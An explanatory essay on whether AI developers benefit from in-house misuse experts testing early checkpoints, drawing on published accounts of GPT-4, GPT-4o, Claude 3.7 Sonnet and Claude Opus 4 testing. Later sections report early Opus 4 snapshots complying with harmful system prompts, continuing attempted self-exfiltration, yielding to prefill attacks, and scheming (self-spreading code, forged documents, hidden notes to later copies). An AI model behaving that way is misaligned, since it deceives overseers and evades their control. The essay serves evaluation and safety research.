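# Do AI companies need in-house misuse experts because staff can test models earlier?

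## The case for staff experts, and what it depends on

Companies that build large AI models test them for misuse before release, checking whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or break into computer systems, and whether its protections would stop that person. Some testers work for the developer, while others work for private organisations under contract or for government bodies, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI).

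Developers also hire their own biologists, chemists and security specialists. One argument for doing so is that employees can test a model while the company is still training it, which leaves time to fix any problems they find. An outside partner has to sign a contract first, and then gets days or weeks with a nearly finished model. On this argument, the same expert is more useful inside the company than outside it. Whether that is right depends on who had which version of a model, for how long, what they found and what the developer changed as a result.

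### From pretraining to release

Training begins with pretraining. The developer runs enormous quantities of text through a neural network and adjusts the network's weights, which are its internal numbers, until it predicts the text well. Post-training follows, in stages that shape how the model behaves, including what it refuses. During both phases, the developer saves copies of the weights at intervals. These copies are called checkpoints, or snapshots, and people can run and test them while training continues. A launch candidate is a late checkpoint that the developer intends to release unless testing shows a problem. For testing, developers may also train a helpful-only model, which answers every request, so that refusals do not hide what the model can do.

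A misuse expert's finding can change different things at different stages of development. Before pretraining, the developer can leave certain documents out of the training data, such as those on enhancing a pathogen. After pretraining, that option is mostly gone, because removing the documents would mean repeating much of the training. A finding about data will therefore usually come from tests on one model and benefit the next.

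During post-training, the expert can still change refusals, which are a model-level safeguard, meaning one trained into the model itself. According to OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), the company tries to have its models refuse explicitly harmful requests. On dual-use subjects (subjects that serve both legitimate research and weapons work, such as virology), the models are meant to give high-level answers but withhold step-by-step instructions and laboratory troubleshooting. Somebody has to decide which details to withhold, and engineers then have to retrain the model and check that they have not broken anything else.

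System-level safeguards are separate from the main model. The usual one is a classifier, a model that labels text as dangerous or harmless so that the system can block dangerous questions and answers. Engineers can retrain a classifier without changing the main model, even after the launch candidate is final or the model has been released.

Developers' safety policies tie release decisions to capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches its "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. At the "Critical" threshold, it must have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release. Early testing is most clearly useful at the Critical threshold, because a test of the launch candidate would come after the safeguards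 were due. At the High threshold, a late finding can still be useful, since OpenAI lists delaying a release, limiting who can use the model and turning off features as possible responses. The finding is wasted only if the company will not do any of these, so part of the argument for early access rests on an unstated assumption that launch dates are hard to move.

### What staff experts do

*Come and work with me on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team* (Heaton, 2025) is an insider's account of the Anthropic group that looks for dangerous capabilities. The group has small sub-teams for biosecurity, cybersecurity and autonomy. They start with threat modelling, which means working out how a model could cause a catastrophe in their field and which abilities it would need. They then design tests for those abilities, run them at scale on current models and try to predict when the missing abilities will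 appear.

Some of these tests measure uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's ability to carry out a harmful task compared with other sources of help. Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) describes small trials the company ran in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. Groups with a recent Claude model seemed to do better than control groups with only basic internet resources, but even the best plan written with a model's help contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Grading the plans takes someone who can tell a workable plan from one that merely reads well.

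Other staff build the protections. Anthropic's job posting *Research/Engineer Scientist, CBRN (Bio/Chem)* covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Its listed duties include training classifiers to separate legitimate research from weapons development, measuring uplift, and contributing to risk assessments that inform release decisions. The company wants machine-learning skill and experience of dangerous pathogens, which it concedes is "a rare combination". Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Mitigations, DeepMind* describes a similar role, in which the engineer is to "de-risk model launches" with defences inside and outside the model.

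The label "misuse expert" covers people with quite different backgrounds and duties. OpenAI asks for at least eight years of technical CBRN experience for its *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist*. That person leads red teaming (attacking a model as a malicious user would), recruits outside experts, reviews what they submit to OpenAI's biology bounty programme and gets other departments to act on the findings. OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks* designs safeguards against cyber misuse. For that role, the company puts deep-learning experience first and lists a background in cybersecurity as only "nice to have".

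### A case in pieces

No developer appears to have published the full timing argument. Readers have to piece it together from job postings, company accounts and outside testers' complaints, which fit together imperfectly.

AI developers say they test models early. OpenAI writes that it runs evaluations during training to get "early and regular" measurements of a model's capabilities. In Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Model Evaluations* role, the engineer builds tests that run during production training and inform training decisions, with dashboards for runs that last several weeks. Past projects listed for Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (RSP Evaluations)* role (RSP stands for Responsible Scaling Policy) include monitoring that "caught capability jumps during model training" and automated analysis that cut evaluation time from days to minutes. Speed also matters near release.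 For another post, Anthropic wants applicants who are comfortable making trade-offs in "time-critical launch windows".

But these are mostly jobs for engineers. Anthropic tells applicants for the Frontier Red Team post that they need no "domain expertise in specific risk areas". Developers that do ask for a biologist say little about work on unfinished models. OpenAI lists no such work among its specialist's duties. The closest match is Anthropic's *Research Manager, Biological Safety*, who is to embed biological safety "throughout the model development lifecycle" and invest in fast, repeatable testing. Job postings are weak evidence, since companies write them to attract applicants and they list duties, not results. Still, the division of labour makes sense, because once a biologist has helped turn a question into an automated test, an engineer can run it on every checkpoint. The biologist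 is still needed for odd results and new questions, but need not be an employee to have written the test. Heaton says the team designs its evaluations with both internal domain leads and external experts.

Anthropic also says, in its 2025 account, that the red team's work "helps us move faster, not slower". It gives the reason that planning evaluations in advance and committing to thresholds let it advance rapidly with confidence. That would hold whoever employed the testers, so it is a different claim from the timing argument. Employees also did not have better access to models in the bioweapon-planning experiments. The outside participants, from a company called Sepal AI, worked with two preview versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of them helpful-only. The Anthropic employees who took part used either another preview version or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was already in production.

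The complaints about short access come from outside testers. Some told Axios for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that they now get days with a model instead of weeks. Researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers and face a cap on their use. Some testers want third parties to test during training, but they do not conclude that companies should hire more staff. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation organisation METR, attributes the short windows to companies granting access voluntarily. If he is right, developers create the shortage themselves and could end it by giving outsiders more time.

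### Four claims to test

Pulled apart, the argument contains four claims that a release can bear out or contradict:

1. Staff test earlier checkpoints than outsiders do.
2. Outsiders' access windows, the time they have with an unreleased model, are too short.
3. Contracts delay outsiders before they can start.
4. Findings that come earlier change what the developer releases.

No technical barrier prevents outsiders from testing early checkpoints. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes checkpoints from various points in training, and helpful-only models, as "black-box" access, in which the tester sends questions and reads answers without seeing the model's internals. This is the shallowest kind of access that lets an outsider use an unreleased model at all. Whether staff can test checkpoints earlier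 than outsiders therefore depends on what developers choose to allow, which can change from one release to the next.

In the same paper, Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with one to three weeks of access can run existing tests and basic attacks, but will often find only the obvious vulnerabilities and usually cannot design new methods or rerun a test that failed. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Actual windows can be far shorter. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, had two checkpoints of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. With a longer window, however, the model may change so much in 20 business days that the outsider has tested something other than what the public gets. The same problem applies equally to an employee who starts testing two months ahead.

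The claim about contracts has the least evidence. Charnock and colleagues recommend common standards so that the two sides "spend less time negotiating terms", and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) suggests contract templates for the same reason. Neither paper gives the length of the delay in days. An agreement can also cover more than one model, in which case the delay mainly affects testing of the first. The later paper is about embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with some of the access that staff have. If that arrangement works, experts will not need to be employees to get early access.

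Supporting the claim that earlier findings change releases requires a dated finding, a repair that followed from it, and some reason to think the same finding a month later would not have led to the same repair. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) provides rough versions of the first two. Over six months, the company spent more than 150 hours with leading biosecurity experts, who used a secure interface without the monitoring that Anthropic applies to its public products. They found that the model sometimes produced accurate, detailed, expert-level knowledge. Anthropic found that straightforward changes in training reduced harmful output, and that classifier filters made it harder to collect the chain of facts an attacker would need. It added both to its public model.

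Expertise did lead to a real fix in that project. But the experts seem to have been partners rather than employees, since Anthropic writes that such work "requires partnerships with trusted third parties". They had plenty of time, though nothing in the account ties their findings to an early checkpoint.

### How many repairs fit in a window

The value of time depends on what the developer does with it. Call one round of testing, reporting, fixing and retesting a feedback loop, and let the retest of one fix double as the opening test of the next round. The number of loops that fit is then

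loops = access window ÷ (days to test and report + days to repair), rounded down.

As an invented example, suppose that testing and reporting take 3 days, whether staff or an outsider does them. Staff have access to the model for 60 days before release, while an outsider has 7 days, or 22 under more generous terms. Fixing a problem takes 2 days if it requires only a classifier fix and 14 if it requires a round of retraining.

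| Access window | Loops with a 2-day classifier fix | Loops with 14 days of retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider, 7 days | 1 | 0 |
| Outsider, 22 days | 4 | 1 |
| Staff, 60 days | 12 | 3 |

Repair time limits the value of early access. With the quick fix, staff complete 12 loops in 60 days, while the outsider completes 1 in a week. With retraining, staff complete 3 and the outsider completes none. If the problem lay in the pretraining data and the repair took six months, the 53 extra days would not let staff complete any more loops than the outsider.

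The middle row matters most for the hiring question. Fifteen more days give the outsider time for one retrained model instead of none, with 5 days left to check that the retraining worked. Slow repairs therefore depend on having more than 17 days, which an outsider can get if the developer permits it. An outsider with a week already has time for one quick repair, though not for the 3 days needed to retest it, and engineers can keep improving a classifier after launch.

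This calculation overstates the advantage of staff in some respects. It assumes that the twelfth loop is as useful as the first, and that a weakness in a 60-day-old checkpoint will still be there in the launch candidate. It also counts an outsider's finding as lost if the window closes before the developer fixes the weakness. But the outsider can report on day 3 and leave, and the developer can spend the next two weeks retraining. The finding then still changes the release, which lacks only an independent retest.

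### Other reasons to hire

Even if a developer gave an outside team the full 60 days, starting from the same checkpoint as its staff, it would probably still want to employ biologists. The reasons have little to do with seeing the model first.

One advantage is daily contact with the engineers who make the repairs. Heaton's team sits inside both the research and the policy organisations at Anthropic. OpenAI's cyber researcher builds safeguards with the product and engineering teams, weighs coverage against delay, usefulness and privacy, then tests the result and tries again. In the example, if good working relations cut retraining from 14 days to 7, staff would fit 6 loops into the same window instead of 3, without seeing the model any earlier.

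Another argument for staff experts is their knowledge of the system. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, says that internal teams deeply understand their systems and how they were developed, while outsiders bring independent methods, specialist expertise and a fresh perspective. It wants outside assessment to complement internal testing, not replace it. Outsiders can check the developer's own tests, apply different ones, or supply expertise the developer lacks.

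The Forum's view of timing gives less support to the early-access argument. It considers reviewing a test's design most valuable early, while the design can still change. But it considers open-ended testing by outsiders most valuable on representative models that are close to release or already released, so that the findings reflect real capabilities "rather than development artifacts". The Forum represents the companies that set the testing windows, so its view warrants some skepticism. Still, the technical point is sound, and it means that some of what staff learn from an early checkpoint will no longer apply by launch.

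Confidentiality is a reason to use employees for some tests, but not all. Anthropic called the details of its 2023 biology findings highly sensitive. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator with access to a helpful-only model or to the classifiers could misuse or leak what they learn, and that evaluators who serve several developers could carry know-how between them. For nuclear weapons, however, confidentiality was a reason to go outside the company. Anthropic relied on the US National Nuclear Security Administration to test Claude in a classified environment because the information was too sensitive for the usual arrangement.

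Permanent staff can also carry a testing programme from one model to the next. Anthropic finished its 2023 project with more experiments to run than it had started with, and wanted to repeat one of them, a comparison of a model with a search engine, on each new generation. A contractor on a long agreement could do this too, and the Frontier Model Forum says one advantage of outside specialists is that developers can call on them "without maintaining large standing teams across every possible risk domain". Developers also need someone on staff to choose the outside specialists and judge their reports, which is much of the job of OpenAI's biosafety specialist.

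### Checking one's own work

The standing objection to in-house testing is that a company checking itself may find what it hopes to find. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that commercial incentives and evaluator bias make self-evaluation structurally incapable of ensuring safety, and that developers scope their tests to confirm that a model is ready for launch when they should be looking for failures. The paper's evidence does not support a claim that strong. Its examples include attacks on AI tools at more than ninety organisations in 2025, but those happened after deployment, and an outsider testing before release would have missed them too.

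The milder version is harder to dismiss. Twelve loops are worth twelve times as much as one only if the tester is looking in the right places. A team that shares the developer's assumptions and launch date can run the same inadequate test twelve times and become more confident each time. The Frontier Model Forum allows for a partial remedy, which is open-ended testing by employees who are sufficiently independent of the teams that run the standard assessments. Anthropic itself called in 2023 for new, impartial third parties to carry out national security evaluations. But outsiders also have reasons to be tactful, since evaluators who depend on developers to grant access voluntarily "have to stay on their good side", as Chan told Axios.

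## GPT-4 and GPT-4o: outside experts on unfinished models

Outside experts were already working on unfinished models in 2022. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and the company began recruiting outside experts that month, about seven months before it released the model on 14 March 2023. "Finished training" seems to mean the end of pretraining, since OpenAI kept changing the model's behaviour until the release.

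### GPT-4's outside experts

More than 50 experts took part. Some came from chemistry, biological risk, nuclear risk or cybersecurity, and others from fields such as law, education and healthcare. The whole programme lasted seven months, but OpenAI doesn't say how long any individual expert had access to the model.

The experts worked with several versions. One was GPT-4-early, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions but had given few safeguards. Others were precursors of the launch version, with safeguards still in development. The report focuses on GPT-4-early and the launch version. It leaves out the base model, the earliest version, which comes straight from pretraining, because OpenAI says the experts had found it hard to use effectively. A base model continues a piece of text and does not reliably answer questions, so a chemist with no machine-learning background may get less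 out of it than out of a later version.

OpenAI's staff did start testing sooner. The company mentions safety tests on earlier checkpoints, before the six months it set aside for safety work, but does not report the results. Staff were also still testing on 10 March, four days before release, when they ran adversarial tests on the launch version. They had tested similar versions in the period leading up to that date.

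The experts compared GPT-4 with ordinary search engines on the same questions about weapons. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, with no loss of accuracy. It could rework some harmful compounds already described in public sources, but the experts could not get it to design new ones. Many answers were too vague to use or contained errors that would have delayed an attacker, and long answers were worse. OpenAI concluded that the main danger was the time saved, because the model could find obscure public information and explain it to non-experts.

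OpenAI used some of the experts' work directly in training. It added red teamers' prompts to a larger set drawn from users, other datasets and AI models. GPT-4 answered the prompts, and a second copy of GPT-4 classified each answer using a written rubric. The rubric distinguished proper refusals from evasive ones, and safe answers from harmful ones. OpenAI then trained the model with rewards for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

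In one published example, an expert from outside OpenAI asked an early version of GPT-4 how to make a dangerous chemical at home with kitchen supplies, and the model gave the steps. OpenAI collected more training data on requests of this kind, and the launch version refused the same prompt. This fix was slow because it required retraining.

The example is good evidence that an outsider's finding can change a release, but not that the finding had to come early. OpenAI does not date the prompt or the repair, and it chose its examples to illustrate particular concerns. The overall figures do not show that early testing was necessary either. GPT-4 complied with requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5, but GPT-3.5 was a different model and the experts' prompts were only part of the training. Determined users could still get around the refusals at launch.

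### Early access to the wrong version

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new computers and acquire money and other resources without human help. ARC connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let it run code, reason in steps and hand work to copies of itself. The tasks included setting up another language model on a new server, running a phishing attack on a chosen person and hiring people online for small jobs.

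ARC found that the versions of GPT-4 it tested were ineffective at replicating on their own. But ARC could not fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the tasks in question, and it never had the final version. OpenAI acknowledges that the final version could handle more text at once and was better at solving some problems, and that these improvements were relevant to ARC's tests. OpenAI says ARC would need to test the deployed model and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge the released model.

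ARC had early access, which is scarce according to the timing argument, but it still could not answer the question about the product. A few days with the launch candidate would have closed one of the two gaps.

### Choosing a version to hand out

OpenAI later explained in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) that it chooses which version of a model to give outside testers based on what it wants to learn.

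Testing a snapshot without safeguards can reveal a model's emerging abilities in time to guide the first rounds of post-training. But a model with no post-training is harder to use, as GPT-4's experts had found, and generally does not show everything it could do. Such versions may also take extra engineering work to provide, because they are not always a normal product of training. When a model has some of its safeguards, testers can attack its refusals while engineers can still retrain them, though its weaknesses may differ from those of the released model.

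Later versions are closer to what the public gets. A version with safeguards both inside and around the model may lack only the monitoring and enforcement that OpenAI applies to live accounts. Tests of the released product examine exactly what the public uses, but they happen after users already have access.

Ahmad and colleagues warn that a result from an early version may be impossible to act on because new safeguards or better capabilities have made it obsolete. The main trade-off in early testing is that it leaves time for repairs but may examine a model that nobody will ever use. Testing the real product avoids this problem, but there may be time only for quick repairs. A long testing window doesn't remove the problem if the tester has the same snapshot throughout. Two short windows, one for an early version and one for the launch candidate, could be more useful.

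Findings from an early version can remain useful, though, because OpenAI turns red teamers' prompts into automated tests that it can run cheaply on later versions. For example, red teamers discovered that GPT-4 could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, which represents data as strings of letters and digits. OpenAI then built further tests of whether one model could encode or compress a message for another to read.

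The paper lists timing among the reasons for choosing internal or external testers, along with subject expertise and the protection of intellectual property. Employees see the first test results and know what the company expects a model to be able to do, so they generally decide which areas to test first and can give outsiders some initial guidance. This is a good reason to have staff who understand misuse, but a more modest one than the timing argument, because the staff's early look helps direct the outside experts rather than replace them. Ahmad and colleagues' one objection to early access for outsiders is that testers with research or business interests of their own gain an unfair advantage from seeing a model first.

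### GPT-4o in four phases

Outside testing was more orderly for GPT-4o, which can take in and produce speech as well as text. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a public account of the model's risks and safeguards, describes work with more than 100 outside red teamers from 29 countries, including specialists in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. From early March to late June 2024, they had access to snapshots of the model at different stages of training and safeguard development.

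| Phase | Red teamers | Version of the model | How they tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early checkpoints still in development | Single exchanges in speech and text |
| 2 | 30 | Checkpoints with early safeguards | Single exchanges and longer conversations, with images added |
| 3 | 65 | Checkpoints and release candidates with improved safeguards | Longer conversations |
| 4 | 65 | Final candidates | Live conversations in the iPhone app |

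The phases add up to 170 places, so some people may have taken part more than once. OpenAI used more testers as the model matured. Ten were enough for a first look at a version that was going to change anyway, while 65 tested the candidates and the last group tested the model in the app that customers would use. This let OpenAI test both an early version and a representative one.

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May, partway through the programme. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen infers from the published dates that red teaming ran for about two and a half months before launch. An AI model compiled the timelines, with human spot checks, but the arithmetic is easy to confirm. As with GPT-4, the figure describes the programme, not any one person's access. It may also understate the time available to test speech, the main focus of the red teaming, because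 the May launch covered text output only.

In testing, GPT-4o occasionally answered in an imitation of the user's voice. This was mostly an unpleasant surprise, but the same ability could help a fraudster impersonate someone. To prevent it, OpenAI used recordings of approved voices as example answers in post-training. It also built a classifier that checks the audio as the model generates it and stops the model if the voice is not the approved one. In OpenAI's internal tests, the system caught every meaningful deviation from the approved voice.

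The deployed version of GPT-4o also correctly refused to identify a speaker by voice in 98% of cases, up from 83% in the early version. Correct responses to questions about a speaker's personal traits rose from 60% to 84%. On these questions, the model should refuse to guess at intelligence but may give a hedged answer about an accent. OpenAI reports that red teamers' data prompted several of its measurements and sometimes helped it generate training data, but it does not say how much red teamers contributed to these gains.

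None of these repairs concerned weapons. OpenAI rated GPT-4o a low risk for both biological threats and cyberattacks. In hacking tests, the model solved 19% of problems at high-school level, none at college level and 1% at professional level, with ten attempts at each. For biology, OpenAI compared people's answers to threat-related questions when they used the internet, GPT-4o or a helpful-only version of GPT-4o. It designed the questions with Gryphon Scientific, an outside firm chosen for its experience with dangerous pathogens. The GPT-4o case is therefore good evidence on whether outsiders can work on early checkpoints and get a product changed, but weak evidence on whether an early biology finding prevents harm.

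### Evaluators without early access

The red teamers used snapshots, but METR and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, had to wait until after the text launch to assess GPT-4o. If either had found something alarming, the public would already have had the text model. METR ran GPT-4o on 86 tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general research, and found no significant increase in the relevant abilities over GPT-4. Apollo thought the model was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming.

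Critics complained in 2024 that this was usual. They said METR had tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 before their releases in 2023 but seemed to have had no special access since. They also objected to developers treating red teaming as a substitute for evaluations. A red teamer might spend about ten hours asking a model questions, while an evaluation team brings tests that took thousands of hours to build. The complaint fits METR's experience with GPT-4o well, but it was a little too sweeping, since Google DeepMind gave outside groups a checkpoint of Gemini 1.5 Pro for "a number of weeks" that year, as miclchen records.

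OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it has supported independent evaluations of early checkpoints before deployment since the launch of GPT-4. That is accurate for ARC's work on GPT-4, but not for METR's and Apollo's assessments of GPT-4o.

METR's evaluators were outsiders in both cases. They had access to early versions of GPT-4 but had to wait for GPT-4o, while OpenAI was giving GPT-4o snapshots to dozens of other outsiders. OpenAI gives no reason for the difference, and METR's own workload may have contributed, but employment cannot explain it. OpenAI chose who would see which version, and it could have chosen differently without hiring anyone.

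The two cases also don't suggest that contracts must use up the time available for early testing. OpenAI began recruiting for GPT-4 as soon as training finished, and a developer that starts that early can settle the paperwork during post-training. OpenAI now requires outside assessors to sign non-disclosure agreements and, by default, gives them models that are "intended to be public or production-ready", with deeper access where an evaluation needs it. That default policy brings outsiders in late. Some later testing periods at other developers were very short, with as little as three working days for UK AISI to test Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026.

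## Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4: testing snapshots during training

The fullest public record of a developer testing its own models during training comes from Anthropic. It covers Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4, released that May. For both models, staff ran the same dangerous-capability tests on successive snapshots, and some of their findings led to changes in later snapshots.

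### Six snapshots of Claude 3.7 Sonnet

According to Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, testing throughout training was a new approach for the company. Staff tested six snapshots:

- one early snapshot with minimal fine-tuning
- two helpful-only previews
- two release candidates
- the final release model

Anthropic says that testing early snapshots let staff watch how capabilities related to catastrophic risk developed during training and adapt their tests to "extended thinking", a new mode in which the model reasons at length before it answers. By trying the tests early, staff made sure they wouldn't run into technical problems later, when they had less time to fix them. Early access helped by improving the tests, and the people who needed it were the engineers who ran them.

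Staff generally ran every test on each snapshot, in both thinking modes where possible. When they had to choose, they prioritized later snapshots, which were more likely to resemble the launch candidate. Some snapshots did better on weapons tests and others on cyber or autonomy tests, so Anthropic gave its decision-makers the highest score any snapshot reached. This partly answers the worry that early results may come from a model nobody will ever use. A dangerous ability still counted if it appeared in only one snapshot, and any error would probably overstate the risk.

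Anthropic's bioweapon-planning trials were its slowest tests and the closest to real misuse. It ran them on earlier snapshots and did not repeat them on the final model. Outside participants scored 24% on average without a model and 50% with one, while Anthropic employees scored 27% and 57%. Both groups had an uplift of about 2.1 times, and Anthropic treated anything up to 2.8 as an acceptable risk in its threat analysis. For the final model, staff checked only that its scores on the automated tests fell within the range of the snapshot that the participants had used.

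Anthropic concluded that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not need stricter safeguards, but saw "a substantial probability" that its next model would, and sped up its work on classifiers and monitoring. This was probably the most valuable warning from the testing, since it came three months before the release of Claude Opus 4. But the warning was based on tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so an outside team that tested the finished version of that model could have given much the same warning at about the same time.

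### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 decision

AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) combines stricter protections against misuse with tighter security. Anthropic's policy requires it once a model could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use CBRN weapons.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 describes a larger version of the same programme. Staff tested several snapshots with safety training, several helpful-only snapshots and the release candidates of both models. The Frontier Red Team reported the results, and a second internal team criticised its report. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the safety policy then considered the release candidates' abilities and the trends during training, and chose the safety level.

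Anthropic repeated the bioweapon-planning trial with groups of 8 to 10 people, and gave every group except the control group a version of Claude without safeguards. The participants came from two outside companies, Sepal AI and Mercor, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded their plans. The control group scored 25% on average, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Every participant's plan had at least one mistake that would have made it fail.

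| Biology test | Anthropic's threshold | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bioweapon-planning trial | Acceptable up to 2.8 times uplift, significant additional risk from 5 times | 1.70 times | 2.53 times |
| First long virology task, best of five attempts | Below 50% rules ASL-3 out, above 80% points to ASL-3 | 55% | 83% |
| Second long virology task, five attempts | Same | 63.5% | 72% |
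| Bioweapons questions answered better than experts | More than 80% of 33 questions | 17 | 17 |

The test results did not clearly establish whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 safeguards. It stayed below 2.8 in the planning trial and far below the threshold on the knowledge questions, where it did slightly worse than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But it crossed the upper threshold on one virology task. After three days of conversations with the model, Deloitte's biosecurity specialists reported that it substantially increased risk in certain parts of the process of acquiring a weapon, but also that it made critical errors that would have stopped many real attackers. Anthropic judged the planning result too close to the threshold to rule out the need for ASL-3, and released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. Sonnet 4 stayed at the lower level, ASL-2.

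Anthropic changed the protections around the model in response to these findings. When staff sent Opus 4 tens of thousands of simple prompts, most of them plainly harmful, it gave slightly more harmful answers than Claude 3.7 Sonnet had, partly because it was better at biology. Staff then reran the biology prompts with the ASL-3 safeguards switched on, and the safeguards blocked every harmful response. Anthropic says it meets its most serious commitments mainly through layers of protection outside the model. A developer can add such layers late if it has already built them, and Anthropic had been working on them since before the February release.

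Few, if any, of the biology results in this account depended on seeing an early snapshot. Tests of early or modified versions sometimes underestimated the final model's abilities. On the first virology task, the final models with safety training scored higher than the helpful-only variants. In the planning trial, the Sonnet 4 group used an earlier snapshot that Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the finished model. The early tests would still have alerted staff to a jump in scores, but the decision was based largely on tests of the late versions.

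Much of the biological expertise came from outside Anthropic. Deloitte wrote the knowledge questions and did the red teaming. Anthropic developed the virology tasks with SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science, and Faculty.ai helped build tests of computational biology. Anthropic also brought in a specialist in bioengineering and biosecurity to assess whether Opus 4 could help experts develop new biological threats. After two days of testing several helpful-only snapshots, the specialist thought the model was unlikely to help experts to a seriously concerning degree.

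Anthropic had no tests of its own to run early for the other three CBRN fields. It relied on the British and American government institutes for chemical risks, and on classified testing by the National Nuclear Security Administration for radiological and nuclear risks. The agency gave Anthropic only high-level metrics and guidance.

### Plans for terrorist attacks

The clearest case of staff finding and fixing a misuse problem during training involved system prompts, the top-level instructions that a developer building a product on Claude can give the model at the start of each conversation. Early snapshots of Opus 4 followed these instructions far too readily, even when they were plainly harmful.

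In one simulated test, the system prompt told the model it was a shopping assistant for the dark web. The model placed orders for fentanyl and stolen identity information, and made extensive attempts to find weapons-grade nuclear material. Under other prompts, early snapshots gave advice on making improvised explosives, breaking into social media accounts and attacking major infrastructure. In a separate set of tests, early snapshots complied almost every time staff asked them to power apps that would deceive their users, such as a medical advice service that sold sham treatments.

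Anthropic's public summary mentions "occasional agreement" with harmful requests such as planning terrorist attacks. The system card is more direct, saying that early candidate models "readily" complied with such requests and that this was the most concerning problem found in testing.

Anthropic does not name the person or test that first exposed the problem. It reports the failure in its alignment assessment, which looked for signs that the model was deceiving people or pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Misuse was not the main focus. For this assessment, alignment researchers built AI agents that pose as users and probe a model in long conversations. They wrote 207 starting instructions, each telling an agent to look for a specific behaviour or try a specific attack, and ran them on each new model generation. A separate model scored the conversations. Staff also spent at least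 20 hours reading transcripts from several snapshots.

While investigating, staff discovered that they had accidentally left a fine-tuning dataset out of training. It was the only one that contained harmful system prompts, so the model had not been trained to refuse them. Anthropic restored the dataset, but it does not think the omission was the sole cause, and says the repair took several changes to its fine-tuning methods over multiple rounds. The final model very rarely complies. When it does, the attacker has usually combined a harmful system prompt with a long "prefill", which is text that a developer writes as the beginning of the model's answer. The prefill often has to include detailed technical knowledge that most users lack.

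Noticing this failure didn't require a doctorate in biology or chemistry, because a request for weapons-grade nuclear material is obviously harmful, and so is an attempt to fill it. A nuclear specialist could have judged whether the model's leads were any good, but that wouldn't have changed the repair, because the model should have refused. The repair required access to Anthropic's training records. An outsider could have seen the behaviour in the snapshot, but not that a dataset was missing.

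An early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 sometimes acted like a character from Anthropic's experiments on deceptive AI and mentioned a fictional chicken company from them. Staff traced this to about 150,000 published transcripts of the experiments in the model's pretraining data. It was too late to remove the transcripts, so staff trained the model on better answers to the same prompts, which largely worked. Anthropic now adds machine-readable markers to the transcripts it publishes so that they can be kept out of later models' training data.

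### Did finding it early matter?

The harmful-instructions failure is better evidence for early testing than anything in the GPT-4 or GPT-4o accounts, because Anthropic says the repair took multiple rounds of changes to the training. In the invented example from the first section, each round of testing and retraining took 17 days. Two rounds would take 34 days, but even the outsider with more time had only 22. Anthropic gives no dates, so the actual repair could have taken much less time or much more. Still, a team that found the problem in the final week would have had to delay the release or ship the model with the repair unfinished.

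The same assessment also found that if Opus 4 believed it had already begun to copy itself out of Anthropic's servers, it generally continued. Anthropic's ordinary training did little to discourage this. Staff added specific training against it only "very late", and the behaviour was still largely present in the released model.

The comparison is suggestive but has two weaknesses. Anthropic says when staff added the training but not when they found the problem, so they may have known about it for some time. The company was also confident that its security would stop a model of this ability from escaping, so it had less reason to delay the release for a better fix.

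The model's weakness to prefill attacks falls between these two cases. An internal test of an early snapshot showed that it was "quite serious". Targeted training reduced it, but it remained slightly worse than in earlier models. Finding the weakness early gave staff time to work on it, but that was not enough to remove it.

### Apollo's advice against release

Apollo Research could assess GPT-4o only after its text launch, but it saw Opus 4 much earlier. Anthropic contracted Apollo to test an early snapshot for sabotage and deception, to reduce the risk of blind spots in Anthropic's own assessment. Apollo reported that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. In some tests, the snapshot tried to write self-spreading programs, forge legal documents or leave hidden notes for later copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably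 have failed in practice and the snapshot was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. But the snapshot schemed so often when deception was useful that Apollo advised against deploying it, publicly or within Anthropic.

The public knows about this disagreement only because Anthropic published it. Fortune (2025) reported the advice and noted that Google and OpenAI had recently been criticized for late or missing model cards.

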